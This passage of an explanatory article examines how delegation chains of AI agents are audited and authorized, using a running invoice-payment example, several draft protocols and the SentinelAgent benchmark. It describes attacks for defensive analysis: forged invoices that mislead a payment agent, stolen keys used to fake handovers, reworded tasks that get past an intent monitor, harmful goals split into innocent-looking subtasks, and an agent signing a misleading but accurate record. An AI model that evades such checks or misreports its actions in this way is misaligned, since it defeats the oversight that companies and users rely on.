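- In a co-signed graph, Halden and the company both sign a statement that contains a hash of the company's record and the contents of Halden's.

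The linked list, the Merkle chain and the co-signed graph all detect a missing middle record or an edited earlier one while the keys are safe. They differ if a thief steals Halden's key and uses it to claim that Dana's company ordered a payment it never requested. With the linked list or the Merkle chain, the thief needs only the key and a copy of one of the company's records. They hash that record, write a new one for Halden that refers to it, and sign the new record with the stolen key. Every check succeeds because neither format requires the company to sign Halden's record. The co-signed graph does require this, so the verifier rejects the forged record.

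| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's | Claim a handover from the company | Succeeds | Fails |
| The company's | Rewrite its record after Halden has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| Either one | Rewrite the end of a chain that belongs entirely to that organization | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both | Invent a handover between the two | Succeeds | Succeeds |

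The first row resembles the gap in Asor's draft, where a hash of the parent doesn't show that the parent agreed. Liu and Yu also prove that, in the co-signed design, someone with only the child's key can't fake a handover without forging the parent's signature.

They tested their software with 27,000 altered chains, and it rejected every one. These tests show that the code enforces the rules, not that the rules are sufficient, because the researchers chose the types of alteration. They then ran a small live system on one computer. A parent agent found a child agent, the child called a tool, and a local language model wrote the reply. Each version of the system completed 30 tasks:

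| Evidence | Average time per task | Size of the evidence | A false handover signed only with the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes | Nothing to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The co-signed version was faster than the linked list even though it needs an extra signature from the parent. The difference is probably random variation, mostly in the language model's response time, so 30 tasks are too few to establish the exact overhead. The model accounted for about 681 milliseconds of each co-signed task, while checking the complete evidence took about 17 milliseconds.

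In another test, on three Amazon cloud servers in separate data-centre zones, all 1,000 co-signed paths passed verification. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0. These times exclude encrypted connections and dedicated key-management services, and neither test involved two real organizations.

The extra signature requires Dana's company to be reachable when its agent hands over work. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, the handover fails. This is probably acceptable for payments between firms, since the company has to send Halden the invoice at that moment anyway. Liu and Yu recommend the linked list within one organization, because a second signature from the same organization adds little.

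Their records also include a signed depth, which the verifier compares with the number of records it received. This reveals a missing ancestor, but wouldn't by itself reveal a missing last record, because the record before it states the correct depth for the shorter chain. The output hash can reveal that gap if the auditor has the executor's reply, since the payment agent's record won't match the reply unless the two agents sent identical text. The auditor therefore has to start from the output in question and find its record, rather than start from whatever chain somebody supplies.

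### Records from every party

Any format that relies on an agent to report each step fails when the agent leaves one out. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses this by having the user's software, the agents and the services keep separate records. It is an individual Internet-Draft (version -01, 7 September 2026, expiring on 11 March 2027).

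For example, a traveller might ask an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each company has only its own log, the traveller can't tell which agent departed from the request, and so which company owes a refund.

The architecture has four types of record. In Dana's case they would contain the following:

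- An interaction record contains her instruction and her approval at 14:00.
- A delegation record states that the orchestrator gave the payment agent authority for three payees until 17:00.
- An action record states that the bank received a request for €1,800 from the executor.
- An authorization transition record states each change in what the agents may do, such as Dana's approval, a revocation or an expiry.

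The agents pass a shared trace identifier along with the work, and each record refers to the event before it, so the auditor can put the records in order. If the executor's step is missing from the agents' own history, the bank's action record still identifies the executor as the caller. If Dana had cancelled the task at 14:10, the transition records would show whether a payment came before or after the cancellation.

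The draft's sample records happen to illustrate such a comparison. They all share a trace identifier. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but in another, the user does not approve writing to the calendar until 10:02. In a third, the agent delegates permission to send email, which no other sample shows it receiving. An auditor would look for mismatches like these, though here they are presumably accidental, since the samples are only meant to show the format.

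Kühlewind and Birkholz want a service separate from the agents to store the records, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute about that agent. They also describe two optional kinds of evidence. Attestation provides evidence of where a record came from, and can include what software was running and its configuration. A transparency log is an append-only list that issues a signed receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or change it unnoticed. For example, if the auditor required receipts from December, the company couldn't write Dana's history in January and pass it off as December's.

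Neither kind of evidence helps if nobody creates a record. The draft's stated limitations include a service that refuses to record what happened and operators who collude across all the roles. If the bank kept no record and the executor reported nothing, the auditor would have only the withdrawal on the company's bank statement.

The architecture lists formats that someone still has to define, and its field names are placeholders. The IETF has not decided whether to do that work. On 22 May, Kühlewind (2026) requested a "birds of a feather" session in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Participants in these sessions discuss a problem and often whether to form a working group. The request's status changed to "declined" on 6 July, with no published reason. According to the IETF chair's report, that month's meeting, IETF 126, had five such sessions, including ones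 on agent communication and collaboration between agents.

AUDIT had a session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The agenda included 30 minutes to discuss the scope and a proposed charter and 10 minutes for the chairs' questions to the participants, but excluded presentations of particular solutions. The IETF does not appear to have announced by early December whether it will form a working group, so the architecture remains an individual proposal.

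### What the records reveal about Dana

If an auditor can reconstruct Dana's afternoon from the record, so can anyone else who reads it. It contains her name, her employer's suppliers, the amounts, the times she was working and the exact wording of her instruction. Halden and the bank don't need most of this to make a payment.

The consequences can be more serious for private tasks. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Their browser history might show that they visited several airlines' websites, but the agent's records could also reveal the illness, the budget and the plan to change jobs. Flanagan worries most that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents could let different services combine what they know about a person.

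Kühlewind and Birkholz recognize that if the airline and a hotel both receive the audit architecture's trace identifier, they can use it to match their records. They suggest using different identifiers for different services, or encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it. When an organization passes work to another, it can also replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code and keep the key in its own audit store. For a transparency log, they suggest publishing only a hash of a conversation and storing the text elsewhere. Even then, the log entry shows when an interaction took place.

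Removing a name afterwards is harder. In HDP, the root signature covers the principal field, so deleting "dana" makes the third check fail. Dalugoda allows issuers to remove the field for recipients that don't need it, but the shortened token must be labeled as an audit record, and nobody may present it for signature verification.

Removing the principal field removes Dana's name, but it also prevents Halden from checking the root signature and therefore from verifying the scope. Someone could change "€2,000" to "€20,000" in the shortened copy, and Halden couldn't detect it. The signatures on the hops remain valid because they cover the root signature's value, not the principal field itself. An auditor who later received the original principal field could put it back and check the root signature again, so the company should keep the full token.

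It would be better for the token to contain a random code instead of Dana's name, and for the company to keep a separate list that connects codes to employees. If the company later has to erase her personal data, it can delete her entry from the list without changing any signed record. This works only if her instruction and the agents' descriptions don't identify her either. Using a new code for every task would also prevent Halden from linking one task to the next. Another option is to sign a hash of her name combined with a random value. SD-JWT, the format in Google's payment protocol, uses this method to let a holder withhold a field without invalidating the signature. HDP version 0.1 has no such feature.

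### Showing only part of the path

The names of the agents can be sensitive too. A list of every agent that handled an invoice could tell Halden how the company organizes its accounts department and which outside services it uses. Prasad and colleagues let the company choose how much of the path each recipient sees (individual draft, version -01, 15 June 2026, expiring on 17 December). The choices for Dana's payment are:

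| Disclosure | What the bank sees |
|---|---|
| Full | The orchestrator, the payment agent and the executor, in order |
| Subset | The agents that the authorization server selects, in order, or none |
| Actor only | The executor |

Each choice comes in two versions, which makes six profiles. In the "declared" version, the bank trusts the authorization server's statement that the path is continuous. In the "verified" version, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token contains a running cryptographic summary of those proofs. If someone has kept the full set of proofs, an auditor can later compare it with the summary, even if the bank saw only the executor's name.

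In return, the company gives up some control at the bank. If the bank sees only the executor, it can't enforce a rule against payments that have passed through a particular agent. Prasad and colleagues therefore consider actor-only disclosure unsuitable when a decision depends on the earlier path. It is probably enough for Dana's payment, since the bank's decision depends on her limits and the executor's identity.

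Dana is still visible when the agents are hidden, because she is the token's subject and not one of its actors. The draft uses an alias for the subject in its privacy-sensitive profiles. But it gives the task one identifier that stays the same at every hop, so two services that each handled part of the task could still match their records.

An optional acknowledgement in the same draft could help with the missing last hop. It lets a recipient sign a statement that it accepted responsibility for a request, without adding itself to the chain. If the executor signed one when it took the job from the payment agent, and the payment agent kept the statement, the executor couldn't later erase its part by deleting its own entry.

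For payments, the company should keep records for as long as someone can dispute or audit the transaction. Dalugoda recommends basing the retention period on the token's expiry time, which limits how much personal data builds up, but Dana's token lasted three hours and the auditor's question came a month later. The company could keep the signed records, the old public keys and the list of codes for the full dispute and audit period, with the list in a separate system that only an investigator can open.

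## What a valid chain does not prove

At 15:31 an invoice for €1,900 arrives in the accounts department's inbox, apparently from supplier A, with a note saying that the department has approved it. Both are forged, and the company owes supplier A nothing. The forger may work for supplier A, or may plan to ask for a "refund" to another account. The payment agent believes the note and writes a token that lets the executor pay exactly €1,900 to supplier A. At 15:35 the bank checks the chain and makes the payment, because the signatures and hashes are correct, the amount is under €2,000, the agents have spent only €1,800 so far, and Dana's deadline is more than an hour away.

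Dana's signed constraints cover the payees, the two limits and the deadline, but the word "approved" appears only in the instruction she typed. The forged invoice contains no hidden commands, so a defence that stops agents from obeying text in documents would not help.

### Three claims about one payment

When Dana discovers the payment, she may insist she never authorized it, while the bank insists she did. They probably mean different things by "authorized."

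| Claim | Evidence in the chain | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| A human authorized this agent | The root grant and the signed handovers, if the company captured Dana's approval properly | True |
| This call is within the grant | The bank's comparison of the payment with the signed constraints | True |
| The human wanted this payment | None | False |

Surapani and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents someone from credibly denying an act. Existing methods reliably provide key-holder non-repudiation, which shows that the holder of a key made a signature. Intent non-repudiation would show that a person understood and intended a particular effect. It remains an open problem because the language model's reasoning between the task the person approved and the final action leaves no cryptographic record.

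More signatures would not close this gap. Surapani and colleagues suggest either asking the person about consequential actions or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction. A proof would be difficult here because whether "pay the approved invoices" covers the payment depends on the company's accounts, not on the wording of the instruction.

Many organizations cannot yet support even the first claim. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

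### Getting "approved" into the grant

The forged invoice succeeded because the signed constraints did not fully describe Dana's task. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, describe this as a general problem. People give agents goals such as "triage these tickets", which no service can enforce directly. OAuth has formats for structured permissions, but there is no widely adopted vocabulary for stating a task's purpose in terms that a receiving service could check without trusting the model that wrote them.

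PAuth, one of the systems reviewed, derives permissions from separate pieces of a natural-language task. Those pieces can be ambiguous, and someone could manipulate the prompt to request more than the user meant. If the software turned "pay the approved invoices from supplier A" into "pay supplier A", the resulting grant would also cover a forged invoice.

Zhou and Zhang separate two obligations that are easy to confuse. The policy must express what the user permits, and the software must then enforce that policy without losing any of it. They state the second obligation as a subset test, which in words is:

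```
effects that the controls allow  ⊆  effects that the approved policy allows
```

In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The policy was right, but its limits were lost when it was translated into a credential. Dana's case is the reverse, because the bank enforced her constraints perfectly, but they were already missing the word "approved". Passing the subset test therefore did not protect her.

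Zhou and Zhang also argue that information can guide a decision without having the authority to make it. The invoice may supply an amount and a reference number, but it should not serve as proof of its own approval. Restricting the format of an answer doesn't prevent forgery. If the payment agent asks "has the department approved this invoice?" and accepts only "yes" or "no", a forged "yes" still releases €1,900. The agent needs to check whether the source of the answer has the right to approve invoices.

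The grant could list the approved invoices or require a signed statement from the accounts system for each one. Either would have stopped the forged note, although urgent invoices would have to wait for the formal process. But fraud could still succeed at an earlier stage if a clerk approves the forged invoice by mistake, because the accounts system will then sign a valid approval for a debt that isn't owed.

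The agents could also use a less exposed plan. Zhou and Zhang recommend comparing different ways to do a task before granting permissions, because one plan can require a permission that another does not. An orchestrator that took invoices from the list of approved invoices instead of the inbox would not need access to the inbox and would not have seen the forgery.

### Other failures that leave the chain valid

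The forged invoice is an example of misuse within scope, which Niyikiza lists among the threats that Attenuating Authorization Tokens do not prevent (individual Internet-Draft, version -01, 15 June 2026, expiring on 17 December). The tokens limit which calls an agent may make, but not which of those calls it chooses, in what order or how often. A company could require a person to confirm each payment, but Niyikiza leaves the design of such approvals to a later extension, and frequent prompts would soon tire Dana.

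Surapani and colleagues propose a more selective rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted content would lose its permission to change anything until somebody authorizes it again. This would work well for an agent that reads the web and occasionally sends an email. For the payment agent, every invoice from outside is untrusted content, so the rule would mean asking Dana about every payment. Asking her only about invoices missing from the approved list would be more practical.

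Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Suppose one agent may read the prices that each supplier charges and another may email suppliers about their invoices. Together they could reveal supplier A's prices to supplier B, even though each agent's token permits every call it makes. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that an attacker can divide a harmful goal into tasks that each look innocent, so an agent that screens only its own task may see nothing suspicious.

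Controlling this requires software that tracks where information came from and blocks it from reaching the wrong recipient. The software has to observe every route between the agents, and if it labels information wrongly, it will either leak data or stop legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues' review also found existing mechanisms weakest in this area. Of the ten families of mechanism they compared, eight did nothing to limit the combined use of information according to the original task, and the other two did so only partially.

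A dishonest root issuer can do more damage than any agent, because it can sign grants in Dana's name that the bank will accept. Niyikiza's tokens provide no way to detect this. Requiring a second signature from a key on Dana's device would help, but the company would have to issue, replace and recover such keys for all its staff. Dana also couldn't approve anything while her device was missing. If somebody steals the server's key, the company must replace it as a trust anchor and reissue every root grant, which interrupts all its agents' work.

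A payment made with a stolen holder key looks exactly like one the agent made, so the records implicate the agent instead of the thief. Secure hardware makes the key harder to copy but requires extra equipment and time, and an attacker who controls the agent's software can still use the hardware to sign.

An agent can also sign an accurate description that misleads its readers. After the forged invoice arrives, the payment agent might record, "Pay supplier A's invoice for €1,900." This accurately describes the payment but omits that the only evidence of approval was a note in an email. Output attestation would show that the agent's host released those words, not that they were a fair account. The company could instead use ordinary software to write the description from the call itself and add the source of the approval and a hash of the invoice. The record would then contain less information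 about why the agent acted, and the hashes would be useful only if the company kept the invoices.

### How SentinelAgent compares intentions

Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that pass on any technically allowed request. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. If each agent in a long chain only checks that a request isn't forbidden, a misunderstanding can pass through all of them. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize and question ambiguous requests.

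Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, turns this idea into an automatic check at each hop. The design is for US federal agencies, where a chain might run from one agency's agent to a contractor's and back. A central program, the Delegation Authority Service, approves and signs every handover. It enforces seven properties:

| Property | What the service requires | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| P1. Authority | Each agent's permissions are a subset of the previous agent's | Fixed rule |
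| P2. Intent | The new task does not contradict the original goal | Word lists and a language model |
| P3. Policy | No handover drops a compliance rule set at the start | Fixed rule |
| P4. Reconstruction | Hashes lead from every action back to the person | Fixed rule |
| P5. Containment | Revocation stops high-risk actions at once and others after a known delay or a later audit | Fixed rule |
| P6. Calls | The agent makes only the API calls on its token's list | Fixed rule |
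| P7. Outputs | The agent returns only the types of output on a list | Fixed rule |

The intent check has three stages. The service first rejects task descriptions that contain suspicious expressions such as "exfiltrate" or "by race". It then uses a natural-language inference model, a small model that classifies whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The first statement describes the original goal and adds that the agent performs only tasks that support it. The second describes the new task. Only a contradiction counts against the task. With this wording, the model wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate tasks, compared with 18% when it received only the bare descriptions of the goal and the task.

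If the model finds a contradiction, the third stage still lets the task through when the description contains ordinary working words such as "verify" or "calculate" and nothing on the list of suspicious expressions. Patil added this exception because the model tended to mistake a change of topic for a contradiction.

The forged invoice would probably pass all three stages. "Verify and pay supplier A's approved invoice" contains no suspicious expression and matches Dana's goal. Even if the model flagged it, the word "verify" would override that result.

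### What the benchmark measures

Patil tested the design on DelegationBench v4, a set of 516 scenarios (150 attacks and 366 legitimate tasks) covering 13 areas of federal work. The attacks include suspicious task descriptions, calls outside the agent's permissions, replayed tokens, and permitted calls that produce forbidden types of output.

| Checks in use | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
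| Intent, with the standard model | 13.3% | 0% |
| Calls | 86.7% | 0% |
| Outputs | 13.3% | 0% |
| Calls and outputs | 100% | 0% |
| Intent, calls and outputs | 100% | 0% |

The complete system detected every attack and blocked no legitimate task, but the checks on calls and outputs achieved the same result without the intent check. Patil acknowledges this and says the intent check's role is to stop some attacks earlier, before an agent receives a token. It stopped 20 of the 150 attacks at that stage.

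Patil also lists a detection rate of 88.3% for the intent check after additional training. That figure comes from cross-validation on 190 examples of government tasks, training on some and testing on the rest, and not from the benchmark's 150 attacks. The training raised detection of the malicious examples from 1.7%, but it also raised the model's false-alarm rate to 12.3%. Patil reports a false-alarm rate of 0% for the whole system because the third stage removes these alarms, but the 88.3% appears to describe the model without that stage. Anyone considering the system would need both rates measured with the same stages switched on.

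The check did much worse against deliberate rewording, detecting only 3 of 23 malicious tasks (13%) that attackers had paraphrased in sophisticated ways. The other checks blocked all 30 attempts in a test where the attacker didn't know the lists of permitted calls and outputs, and all 45 in another that used tricks such as altered web addresses and unusual capitalization.

Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the three checks could detect it. The perfect score therefore shows that the software handles the attacks it was made for. The forged invoice uses a permitted call, produces a permitted type of output and has an innocent description, and Patil concedes that an attack with all three features would succeed.

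### What Patil proves and what depends on a model

Patil used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified design can reach, to test all the properties except intent. It examined 2,744,789 states in the largest version and found no violation. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with one another, but Patil checked only the design, not the roughly 350 lines of Python that implement it. Patil compares the guarantees to those of a programming language, which hold only if the compiler is correct. Patil's guarantees also fail if someone takes over the central service. In simulations, requiring signatures from two of the service's three copies protected it against one faulty copy.

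Patil also checked all 126 combinations in which an attacker evades one to six of the seven properties, and found that at least one restriction always remained. When each agent had 11 possible actions, an attacker who evaded a single property could take at most one of them. This limits the harm, but the attacker could still make the payment if that is the remaining action.

The intent check has no comparable guarantee. Patil gives a formula for the chance that a malicious task gets through, based on the precision of the model and of the word filter. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, but the chance of missing an attack depends on the share of attacks that raise an alarm. A filter that raised one correct alarm and missed a thousand attacks would have perfect precision, so the formula doesn't set an upper limit on the chance that a malicious task gets through.

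Patil also argues, by analogy with a theorem about computer programs, that no fixed procedure can judge the intent of natural-language tasks without error. One of the paper's own examples supports this more simply. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. A checker that receives only those words, whether it is a language model or a fixed rule, must give both tasks the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them.

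### Whether an intent check is worth having

Intent checks can detect problems that fixed limits miss. If the payment agent asked the executor to "collect supplier A's bank details for resale", an intent check might stop the task even though the executor could read those details. The check is also fast, taking about 15 of the 20 milliseconds needed to verify a handover in Patil's prototype, far less than an agent's language model usually needs to respond. And if the check can only refuse tasks, an attacker who manipulates it gains no permission that the token didn't already contain.

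The objection to such a check is that it relies on a model that can be deceived, which the chain was meant to avoid. Patil describes the central service as immune to prompt injection because it doesn't follow instructions in the text it examines. An attacker therefore can't give it new orders, but can still word the text so that the model reaches the wrong answer. The attacker can also try repeatedly. If each rewording had an independent 88.3% chance of being detected, six attempts would give better than even odds that at least one got through. The service should therefore suspend a task and alert someone after a refusal, not just wait for a better description.

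A larger problem is that people may rely too much on the check. If Dana's company raised her agents' payment limit because "the system verifies intent", a check that only adds refusals would have indirectly given the agents more authority. Surapani and colleagues recommend using safeguards inside the model as a first filter and leaving the final decision to independent controls. The same division makes sense for intent checks, which can stop a task or send it to a person, but passing one should never replace a limit or an approval.

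Even a perfect comparison of the agents' intentions with Dana's would not have caught the forged invoice. Dana wanted the agents to pay approved invoices, and every agent in the chain was trying to do that. They mistakenly believed this invoice was approved, and they could have discovered the mistake only by checking a reliable record of approvals.

### Whether Dana has to answer for the payment

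The chain shows that Dana gave the agents authority, but not whether she is accountable for the result, that is, whether she must explain it or bear the consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al.) treats authority, responsibility and accountability as things that a delegation has to assign explicitly, because passing on a task does not determine who is accountable for it.

One proposal is that liability should follow the contracts between neighbouring parties. Suppose Halden runs the payment agent for the company and hires another firm to run the executor. If that firm causes a loss, the company claims from Halden, which can't avoid responsibility by blaming its subcontractor. Halden then claims from the firm. This works between organizations that can pay compensation, but an agent has no money of its own. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*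 (2026) adds that a human operator behaves more carefully because the consequences may affect them later. When an AI system makes a mistake, the response happens outside the process that chose the action.

In a long chain, it may be unclear who is answerable, and Tomašev and colleagues don't think a user can reasonably audit distant sub-agents. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. In practice, the agent's operator would accept the liability. Halden would presumably charge more for taking on that risk, and stopping to ask would delay payments and send Dana more prompts.

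They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person with little real control is included mainly to take the blame. A delegation chain could make this more likely, because Dana may be the only human it names. The chain wouldn't identify the developer who left "approved" out of the constraints or the manager who let the agents use the inbox. It would be fair to hold Dana responsible for the terms she saw and could have changed, but not for omitting a check she had no way to make.

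In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as their own legislation. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the law covers AI systems with unpredictable outputs, but it does not use the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they could imply that the systems have a will of their own.

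Between the company and supplier A, the €1,900 payment would therefore probably count as the company's act, since Dana was using the agents for her employer. The company could still try to recover the money by arguing that it paid a debt that didn't exist, because Article 7 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules. A claim against the bank would also depend on the account agreement and the applicable payment law. Employment law and the company's own rules, not the Model Law, determine whether the company may discipline Dana.

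Businesses can settle some of these questions by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have drafted terms for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Version 7, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft that the institute has not approved. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

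- an action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected
- an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives set by the system's user

The payment to supplier A was within every numerical limit, but it did not serve the objective of paying approved invoices. Under the first and third definitions, the outcome could therefore depend on whether the parties had written down that objective or only the limits. Under the second, supplier A could argue that businesses should expect that agents will sometimes accept a convincing forgery.

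Another draft term requires each party to ensure that its system's settings match the objectives in the contract. If the contract limited the agents to approved invoices and the company's software enforced only payees and amounts, the company might itself be in breach. Its agreement with Halden should therefore specify what counts as approval, which system must confirm it, and who bears the loss when a payment passes every check but nobody owed the money.
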